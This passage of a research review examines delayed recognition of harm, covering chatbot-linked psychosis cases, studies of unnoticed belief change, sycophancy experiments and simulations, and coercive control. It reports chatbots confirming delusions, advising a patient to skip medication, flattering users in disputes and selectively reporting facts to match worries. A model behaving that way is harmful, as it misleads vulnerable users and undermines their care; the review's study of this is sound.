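Doctors' case reports give better dates, but there are few of them, and doctors are more likely to write up striking cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) covers the treatment of a 19-year-old man who thought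 online media were sending him coded messages. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. A fifth patient, a Danish student in his twenties with no history of mental illness, believed he belonged to a secret movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs.

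| Patient | From first visible signs to hospital or clinic | Who raised the alarm | How the chatbot's role came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 7 days | Parents | Parents took her phone and found three months of messages |
| Woman, 26 | Not stated; hospital admission came several hours after ChatGPT wrote "You're not crazy" | Not stated | Doctors reviewed her chat logs |
| Danish student, twenties | 8 weeks | Family | He mentioned ChatGPT on arrival; his psychiatrist read the log months after discharge |
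| Man, 19 | Not stated | Not stated | Parents and a peer-support worker described his use after six weeks of poor response to treatment |
| Man, thirties | About 7 days | Partner and a friend | He and his partner described it at the hospital |

Someone close to the patient raised the alarm in all three cases where the reports identify who did. The man in his thirties went to the emergency department willingly, but he was mainly worried about his insomnia. He later wrote, "At the time, I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever".

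He had also asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that "mania usually comes with a loss of insight" and treated his question as a sign of strength. He had fixed grandiose delusions when he asked, so asking whether something is wrong is weak evidence of insight. The chatbot's answer also gave him a reason to trust his own judgement. In the emergency department, he turned down an antipsychotic, citing advice from a chatbot.

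For the 13-year-old, the delay depends on what counts as the start. Her parents took her to hospital a week after she stopped sleeping and began to behave strangely. But her messages with the chatbot went back three months, and she later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. The harm may have started at any point in those months, so the delay could be anywhere from one week to three months. She also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, and was eventually diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

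The Danish student's case has the longest documented gap between presentation and attribution. His family noticed a marked change on a trip eight weeks before he went to hospital. He then saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve a little. When he arrived at the emergency department, he said some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. He kept using ChatGPT in the ward, where it continued to confirm his beliefs. Three weeks after discharge, he knew he had been psychotic.

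About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about American chatbot cases. It said the paper had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole log, saw for the first time how grandiose the delusions had been, and settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms. This was roughly eight months after his family first noticed a change. He may have blamed the chatbot much sooner himself, but his doctors had not. Like James in New York state, he came forward because of a newspaper story about other people.

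The 26-year-old's crisis developed faster. She had gone 36 hours without sleep while on call and then spent another sleepless night with ChatGPT before the hospital admitted her. Slow recognition is unlikely to have been the main problem, since there was so little time to recognise anything. Her experience with large language models and her understanding of how they worked did not protect her. The hospital discharged her after seven days, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after another stretch of poor sleep, the delusions about her brother returned.

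Timing varies as widely in other published cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) tabulates reports and reviews, including the timing of onset, but many entries record only that symptoms progressed during long or repeated use. One entry covers 36 cases from the press, in which harm followed anything from less than 48 hours to months of use. The review behind that entry, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which family or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, has since heard from users "and especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research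 on AI chatbots*.

Hospital cases probably make discovery look faster than it is. Someone who shouts from a balcony or stops sleeping altogether will soon come to a doctor's attention, but someone who gradually stops seeing friends and still goes to work may never do so, in which case no psychiatrist will write a case report about them.

### What medical records contain

Two research groups have looked for cases in the records of large psychiatric services. Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The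 most common problem was worsening delusions, which affected 11 patients. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search for AI keywords at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, limited to patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and sorted 73 patients into three groups. In 28 patients the psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The centre gave mental health care to 215,712 patients in the period, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), so the 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use were 0.013% of the total.

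The Danish figure of 38 is about 0.07% of patients, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it covers every kind of harm. Worsened delusions alone come to about 0.02%, not far from the Vanderbilt rate. Both rates include only documented cases, so the true number could be much higher. A case is documented only if the clinician learns about the chatbot, considers it relevant and writes it down.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas warn that clinicians do not routinely detect a chatbot's influence on patients' decisions about their health. Their patient had been in treatment for six weeks before his doctors learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It had told him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses, which probably helps explain why the medicine seemed not to work. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that in some cases patients did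 not hide that they used a chatbot but withheld what they had told it. The Danish student's doctors knew that he used ChatGPT but not what it had written to him.

A change in how often clinicians ask about chatbots can also look like a change in harm. If psychiatrists ask one patient in ten and later ask one in three, recorded cases will more than triple even if nothing else changes. The Danish records showed a clear rise in cases over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of this rise to greater awareness among staff. He also calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". The Danish team searched notes only up to June 2025, before most of the press coverage, when few clinicians would have had a reason to ask about chatbots.

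The same problem affects the Vanderbilt dates. Twenty-four of the 28 patients presented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a model the researchers note was known for sycophancy. That period covers about 23 of the 40 months they searched, so an even spread would have put about 16 patients in it. The excess is real, but over the same months more people were using chatbots and more doctors were hearing about the problem. Neither these records nor the 86 dates in the survey can separate the effect of one model from those trends.

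### Which came first

Heavy chatbot use may also be a result of psychosis. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are having confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers", so they turn to a chatbot that is always available. The raters' judgements fit this explanation better than the possibility that chatbots set off psychosis in people who had never had it. In 64% of the cases, the raters thought the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and they rarely thought it had brought on new ones.

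The first-episode figure may also be partly due to how psychiatrists take histories. A psychiatrist meeting a patient for the first time usually takes a full history, and may be more likely to hear about chatbot use than one who has known the patient for ten years.

Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis would occur by chance. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from RAND, a research organisation, showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Those are also the peak years for the onset of psychosis. If chatbots had no effect, about 22 of every 100 new patients of that age would still have asked one for mental health advice. A record of chatbot use is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, although chance overlap doesn't explain the cases of patients who spent most of their waking hours talking to a chatbot.

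The 185 accounts can't establish the order of events either. Raters judged that 44.9% described a first episode of mental illness, but they often disagreed about this (kappa 0.35). They made this judgment almost twice as often for relatives' accounts as for users' own. However, 54.7% of users reported an existing psychiatric diagnosis, and the relatives' form had no question about one. Some illnesses that seemed new in relatives' accounts may therefore have existed already.

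The individual cases contain evidence both for and against the chatbot as a cause. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's mania. Pierre and colleagues observe that the woman's second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that the chatbot's role could have been coincidental. But after reading the logs from before her first admission, they concluded that it had clearly helped the delusions to form. The Danish student and his doctors agreed that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, although he was also under strain from serious illness in his family and an unfinished thesis.

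A chatbot can do harm even when the psychosis came first, so the delay in recognising that harm should be counted from when the harm began. The 19-year-old was already ill when his doctors prescribed medication, and Noah's advice to skip doses can only have begun after that. The harm from that advice went unrecognised for about six weeks. Counting from his first symptoms would add months in which the chatbot may have played no part.

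Chat logs might show the order of events if researchers can match them with other records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records. If a patient's sleep and behaviour changed before the long conversations began, the illness probably came first. If the long conversations came first, and the strange ideas appeared in the chatbot's replies before they appeared in the patient's messages, the case against the chatbot would be much stronger.

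## Experiments in which beliefs changed without people noticing

Someone with no chat log to reread has to rely on memory to tell whether their beliefs have changed, and people remember their own past opinions badly. In a forced-compliance experiment, participants argue for a position they do not hold, which often shifts their own opinions. When the psychologists Bem and McConnell ran one in 1970, the opinions participants remembered holding beforehand closely matched the ones they held afterwards. Critics replied that the order of the questions could have produced the match, because someone who gives two ratings in a row may try to be consistent.

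Goethals and Reckman found a similar pattern in 1973. They put high-school students who agreed with each other about busing pupils to integrate schools into small discussion groups, each with a confederate who argued the opposite. The students moved towards the confederate's view. When they recalled their original opinion, what they remembered was closer to their new opinion than to the one they had first given.

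### Recalling an old belief

These early experiments dealt with attitudes (what people favour or oppose). *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) tested beliefs about whether something is true. At the start of a semester, American psychology students rated the statement that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only those with firm answers (1 to 3 or 7 to 9).

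Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students each read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They rated the statement again and handed in the sheet. On a new sheet, they circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment repeated this with 117 students. In the averages below, 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view, whichever side that was, and 5 means unsure.

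| Group | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, text against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, text supporting their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, text against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second experiment, text supporting their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a text arguing against their view moved by an average of 1.79 points but recalled moving only 0.44, about a quarter as much. The figures in the second experiment were almost the same, at 1.74 and 0.44.

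Some of this probably comes from choosing students with firm answers, since a few of them would have given a milder answer the second time whatever they read. Even students whose text supported their view drifted slightly towards the middle. After subtracting that drift, roughly two-thirds of the change was still missing from what students remembered.

Careful reading did not help students recall their old belief. Those who recognised more sentences from the text or answered more questions about it did no better. Question order is also unlikely to explain the poor recall, because Wolfe and Williams later varied the order and it made no difference.

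They offer two explanations, which could both be right. After people read a text, it comes to mind most easily, so it influences their answer to any question on the topic. People may also assume their views are stable, and so infer what they used to think from what they think now. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed this second explanation in 1989.

To notice that a belief has changed, a person has to compare it with what they used to believe. If they reconstruct the old belief from the new one, the two will look similar however much the belief has changed. A user who was once idly curious about whether a chatbot is conscious, and is now certain that it is, could sincerely remember having half suspected it from the start.

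The same bias could work in reverse after recovery. Someone who now thinks their delusion was absurd may remember having more doubts at the time than they did, which would make first-hand accounts of harm unreliable about when the person began to recognize it. This is only a reasonable guess, since nobody in these experiments was recovering from a delusion. The students also had little at stake, since few were parents, and forgetting a number from weeks earlier is not surprising.

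### Writing assistants that change opinions

In experiments with AI writing assistants, people's opinions shifted within a single session, again without their noticing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell University. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, with a bias for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

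Jakesch's team compared people who had the assistant with people who did not. The comparison can show that the assistant changed opinions on average, but not whose opinions it changed, so a participant who said the assistant had no effect on them might have been right.

The researchers later sent participants a debriefing that explained what the experiment had found. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that 1,469 people completed it, in a median time of 109 seconds. Outside an experiment, nobody sends such a message. The researchers thought the shift in participants' views was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

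Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, March 2026). They preregistered both, filing their plans before collecting data. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the position favoured by the autocomplete suggestions, and a majority were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Participants also tended not to notice that their own thinking had changed, according to Scientific American.

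Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The summary adds that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased view themselves. Bem and McConnell had their participants do something similar, but those participants knew they were arguing for someone else's position. A person who accepts half a sentence from an assistant may feel that the whole sentence was their own idea.

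The researchers warned some participants before writing, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither warning made a difference. "Nothing helped," senior researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American.

Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which participants classified images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them reduced how much of the bias they picked up. One likely reason for the difference is that participants could check the AI's answer against the tissue sample, whereas there is nothing similar to check for the death penalty. If so, a warning would help chatbot users only with claims they can check. Brooks suspected more than once that his discovery was not real, but he lacked the training to test it.

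Another objection is that the researchers deliberately biased the assistants. *Reactive Writers* (2026) responds that even supposedly neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to favour some framings and examples over others. This makes some influence likely in ordinary products, but does not show that it is as large as in these experiments.

Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* noticed helpful influence from algorithms more readily than harmful influence. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and one that made random errors, then rated how much each had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Asking chatbot users whether a chatbot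 has affected them could therefore produce mostly reports of benefit, even where the harm was just as large.

### Agreeable advice about real conflicts

A sycophantic chatbot pushes people further towards what they already believe, which may be harder to notice than the writing assistants' push towards positions the researchers had chosen. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) studied this kind of influence in advice about personal conflicts.

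The researchers first tested 11 AI models on three sets of text, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average.

In three preregistered experiments, participants received either sycophantic or critical replies. In the first two, they imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat. The percentages below compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones.

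| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for participants' own conflicts, where they knew more and probably already had firmer opinions. On the 7-point scales, the live chat raised their sense of being right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

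Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that such descriptions were about as common for the sycophantic chatbot as for the critical one.

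Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford University (2026) that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". But users who know this about chatbots in general evidently don't always spot it in a reply about their own quarrel. One possible reason is that people look for bias only when a chatbot contradicts them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports another three experiments in which participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

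Distrust of AI did not protect participants either. When Cheng and colleagues labelled the same reply as coming from a human or from an AI, participants trusted the version labelled as AI less and rated it lower, but it affected their judgement just as much.

The experiments may overstate the effect of flattery alone. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often took these as approval. The evidence that people didn't notice the effect is indirect, because it comes from how they described the chatbot. Someone can call an adviser fair while knowing that the advice changed their mind.

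### Ratings from ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs in 1.5 million real Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

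A severe risk of false belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Claude most often created the risk by validating something the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users cannot look that up, so they may never find out that Claude was wrong.

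The researchers then searched for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of a distorted action in 0.018%, but none of distorted moral judgement. This may be because of how they searched. A user's later actions can reveal a false belief, but to find distorted moral judgement the researchers relied on users expressing regret or resentment. A user whose values shifted without their noticing would have nothing to regret, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that harm can occur without such signs.

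In the separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of risk. Among conversations in which users had acted, those about false beliefs still scored above average, while those about messages written by Claude scored below it. These are different conversations, so the ratings do not show that anyone changed their mind.

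The difference probably depends on how soon users get feedback. Someone who sends a message may get an answer within the hour and see that the message went badly or did not sound like them, but a belief that a neighbour is spying gets no such reply. A developer who trains a model on user ratings would therefore correct for regret about messages while rewarding the validation of false beliefs.

### The model of an ideal reasoner

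People forget their old beliefs and approve of flattery. Kartik Chandra and colleagues tested whether a more careful thinker would be safe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who forgets nothing and calculates perfectly.

In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts out giving each possibility 50%. Every round of conversation has four steps:

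1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of news. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two items at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it is false.
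4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A report of danger is 60% likely if vaccines are dangerous and 40% likely if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose she begins by voicing a worry and the chatbot keeps confirming it:

| Reports of danger in a row | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
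| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | over 99% |

As her belief grows stronger, she voices the worry more often, which gives a sycophantic chatbot more chances to confirm it. The chatbot does not aim to frighten her. If she had begun by saying that vaccines were safe, it would have pushed her towards the truth in the same way.

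Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, the risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up random claims also misled some users, but always fewer than a sycophantic one.

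#### If the chatbot can only tell the truth

Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced the risk in the simulations but did not remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to report. An impartial chatbot would report danger 40% of the time if vaccines were safe and 60% of the time if they were dangerous. But a chatbot that picks from two pieces of news to match a user's worry can report danger whenever at least one of them points to it. If vaccines are safe, the chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. As long as the user keeps voicing the worry, she hears true reports of danger slightly more often than she would from an impartial chatbot if vaccines were dangerous.

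#### If the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. At first, she considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and she revises this estimate after each round. In the first round, she therefore gives a 50% chance that the reply is sycophantic. If she voices a worry, a sycophantic reply will certainly confirm it, so a report of danger is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% likely if vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% likely if they are safe. The report raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to only 53%, while the unsuspecting user's belief would rise to 60%.

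If the chatbot then agrees with the same worry every time, she increasingly suspects that it would have agreed anyway. With these settings, her belief never passes 60%, however long the chatbot keeps agreeing. A chatbot that sometimes disagrees is more dangerous to her, because its agreement seems to carry information. This fits the simulations, in which her risk was significantly above that of a user with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, and declined from 60% upwards.

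Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which is around the rate at which this user begins to notice the sycophancy. But when the sycophantic chatbot was also truthful, she was worse at detecting the sycophancy, and her risk kept rising as it increased. Preventing false statements could therefore make flattery harder to notice for users who are watching for it.

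Real users do not always become more sceptical when they notice flattery. Chat transcripts show that Brooks suspected his chatbot of sycophancy while he was still caught up in his theory. Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice, also came to suspect sycophancy while he still held his belief. In other research that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who detected sycophancy accepted it, and one said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

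### How far this explains clinical cases

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This isn't quite right, because even someone who reasons badly can avoid being misled by ignoring the chatbot. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas most people have friends, newspapers and doctors. The model better fits someone who has withdrawn from everyone else, as 84% of the relatives' accounts in the Human Line survey described.

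The starting point of 50% also matters, because few people begin by thinking it as likely as not that they have broken the world's encryption. A user who gave such an idea a 1% chance would need 23 more confirmations than contradictions to become 99% sure. At first she would also voice the idea in only about one round in a hundred, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm her doubts. The model shows how someone unsure of an idea can become certain of it, but not where a strange idea comes from. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT itself supplied the claim about encryption. The researchers set the model's numbers arbitrarily, within what seemed plausible.

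The experiments on people have the opposite problem. They measured real changes, but only small and brief ones. Cheng and colleagues' survey with imagined conflicts took 12 minutes, and the one with a live chat took 20. Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, 900 times as long as the live-chat survey. Researchers can't estimate the effect of those hours by multiplying a one-point shift by 900, because repeated small shifts might add up, as they do in the simulations, or each might fade before the next, as Jakesch's team expected of theirs. Cheng and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the conversation, so their results don't show which happens. Cheng's team also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Researchers cannot ethically try to give people delusions, so experiments like these will always produce much milder effects than those in the clinical cases.

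The students in Wolfe and Williams' experiments also differ from people with delusions in that they changed their minds when they read arguments against their view. Forgetting an earlier opinion is normal, whereas loss of insight is a psychiatric symptom. Someone who is losing insight could also misremember their old beliefs, and would then have even less to compare the new ones with. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record the beliefs of heavy chatbot users every few weeks and ask them each time what they had said before.

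The experiments also may not have tested the right feature of chatbots. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, points out that people use "sycophancy" for several things, including validating a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring the user's emotions. It suggests that feeling understood may itself draw a person in, whatever the chatbot is agreeing with. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to participants' judgement, which seems to count against this. But their participants read one warm message about an imaginary quarrel, which probably didn't make anyone feel understood the way months of nightly conversation might.

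## Coercive control: why people inside an abusive relationship recognise it late

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring and domination by a partner or relative, with or without physical violence. The American sociologist Evan Stark set out the theory of coercive control in a 2007 book. Abusive relationships can last for years, far longer than most experiments, and many people who have left one say they were slow to recognise the abuse.

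### From incidents to a pattern

Stark argued against what he called the "violent incident model", which *Looking Beyond Domestic Violence* (Stark, 2012) describes as equating abuse with separate assaults and judging their severity by the injuries they cause. He accepts that policing on this basis has reduced serious and fatal violence, but says it has done little for women's long-term prospects. A man who checks his wife's phone, keeps her wages and complains about her friends may do nothing on any one day that looks serious. Together, these acts take away the money and support she would need to resist any of them.

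Abuse can go unpunished when nobody adds the incidents up. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) describes Marianne Hester's research in Northumberland, where more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to be punished after his 50th offence than after his first.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes they have experienced, capped the number of crimes it counted for each victim. When Sylvia Walby and colleagues removed the cap, they found that violence against women had been rising since 2009, because a growing share of victims had suffered many attacks.

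Walby nevertheless became a critic of the new approach. She and others worried that police would neglect ordinary assaults if the emphasis moved from injuries to something as intangible as "control". Stark and Hester acknowledge that they have a stake in the policies they review.

### Why people don't see it

Socialcaretalk's *Coercive Controlling Behaviour*, a British guide to women's experiences of abuse, explains that coercive control often seems caring and romantic before it becomes restrictive. People may also move their own limits as the behaviour gets worse. *A Latent Class Analysis of Reproductive Coercion Experiences* cites a study of women who had used a domestic violence shelter. The women could say which acts were intolerable, but they tolerated more from a partner, and the researchers compared their limits to a "wavering line in the sand". Some found it easier not to call their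 partner violent if he had never done the particular acts they considered intolerable.

Some people notice abuse quickly. StepChange, a British debt charity, surveyed people who had been forced or pressured into borrowing, which is known as coerced debt. It found that 49% had not immediately seen the behaviour as wrong, and 42% said they had thought nothing was wrong at the time but now knew better. These answers depend on how well people remember what they used to believe.

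Isolation removes the people who might object. In *Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men Who Have Sex with Men's Experiences*, an interview study in four Celtic nations, most participants recognised the abuse only through friends or professionals, or after the relationship had ended. One participant, Ryan, thought a friend had probably known, but "it wasn't obvious to me at all". Another, Blair, had no other friends nearby and kept going back, though he said he knew the relationship was wrong. Isolation can therefore keep someone in a relationship even when they recognise the abuse.

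Self-blame gives the victim another explanation for what is happening. In Socialcaretalk's *What is domestic violence and abuse?*, Jessica says she blamed her husband's growing demands on her own failings and thought, "I should try harder". Every new demand then seemed to confirm that she had not tried hard enough. She recognised the abuse only when she stopped trying to please him. Her account explains how self-blame could delay recognition, but interviews like this cannot measure how often it does.

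#### Kindness and cruelty

According to traumatic bonding theory, abuse that alternates with kindness can strengthen a victim's attachment to the abuser. Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested this with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had suffered physical violence. They measured the women's attachment, self-esteem and trauma symptoms twice, six months apart. The strongest predictors of attachment after separation were how intermittent the abuse had been and how the balance of power had changed. Many women still felt attached at the second interview, although they had stayed away.

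This is reasonable evidence that intermittent abuse and attachment go together, but weak evidence about recognition. All the women had already left, and the study did not record when they first saw the relationship as abusive. Attachment also doesn't imply late recognition, since a woman can miss a man she knows was cruel to her. The study can't rule out that more attached women remembered more of the good periods. Later reviewers have also been cautious. Anderson and Saunders (2003) call traumatic bonding a hypothesis, and *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* finds no widely accepted theory of why victims become attached to abusers.

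#### Having no name for it

Many people think of domestic abuse as physical violence. *Intimate partner violence linked to gambling* reports interviews with older women, some of whom recognised the abuse only many years later, once the subject received more publicity. One had believed she was "in a poor relationship, where there wasn't much money", but her partner was depriving her of basic needs. A partner's gambling problem sometimes also hid the abuse by offering a more sympathetic explanation for his behaviour.

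The usual picture of abuse also leaves out same-sex couples. In *Affective Barriers to Accessing Professionalized Intimate Partner Violence Services Among LGBTQ People*, an Australian study, 20 participants had no general idea of abuse that fitted their experience. Even some who already knew about abuse in LGBTQ relationships did not recognise it in their own.

Some numerical evidence suggests that having a name for the abuse helps victims. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Counting the Cost* (2025) found that nearly 60% of victims who had heard of economic abuse sought help, compared with 41% of those who had not. The charity concludes that "awareness works". But some women may have learned the term from the people they asked for help, which would produce the same gap.

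### Abuse that victims don't call abuse

Researchers can estimate how many people don't recognise abuse by asking them about specific acts and, separately, whether they feel abused. *Labeling dating abuse* (2015) did this with 709 young women at school or college in Spain. While 71% met the researchers' behavioural definition of abuse, 6.2% said they were abused.

The size of that gap depends on how abuse is defined. *Unperceived dating violence among Mexican students* (Cortés Ayala, Bringas Molleda and colleagues, 2014) used a 42-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 168 and counted any score above zero as victimisation, so a partner who has once been cold or unreliable can count as an abuser.

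The questions about fear are more convincing. Of the 3,495 students, 3,072 said they had never felt abused. Of these, 466 had been afraid of their partner and another 703 had felt trapped without being afraid, which together is 38%. Feeling trapped does not necessarily mean abuse, but these students had noticed that something was wrong without attributing it to how their partner treated them.

A British figure covers coercive control more directly. *49% of survivors do not recognise what they experienced as domestic abuse*, a local news report in South West Londoner, cites Crime Survey figures on people who had been through coercive control. Only 29.6% of them regarded it as domestic abuse, while 49.3% did not, and the rest did not know or did not want to answer. The category is inexact because the Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, has no single measure of coercive control.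 ONS (2025) explained that the survey's questions cannot capture everything the criminal offence requires. Some of the 49.3% may therefore have described behaviour that a court would not count as coercive control.

The survey's new questions describe more kinds of controlling behaviour. They raised the estimated number of adults who had ever experienced domestic abuse from 10 million to more than 12 million, according to BBC News' *Millions more counted as domestic abuse victims as definition widens*. The extra two million include both people whom the wider definition newly counts and people who could report their abuse only once a question described it. The questions are now permanent, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of CSEW domestic abuse estimates* (2026).

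### How long it takes to reach help

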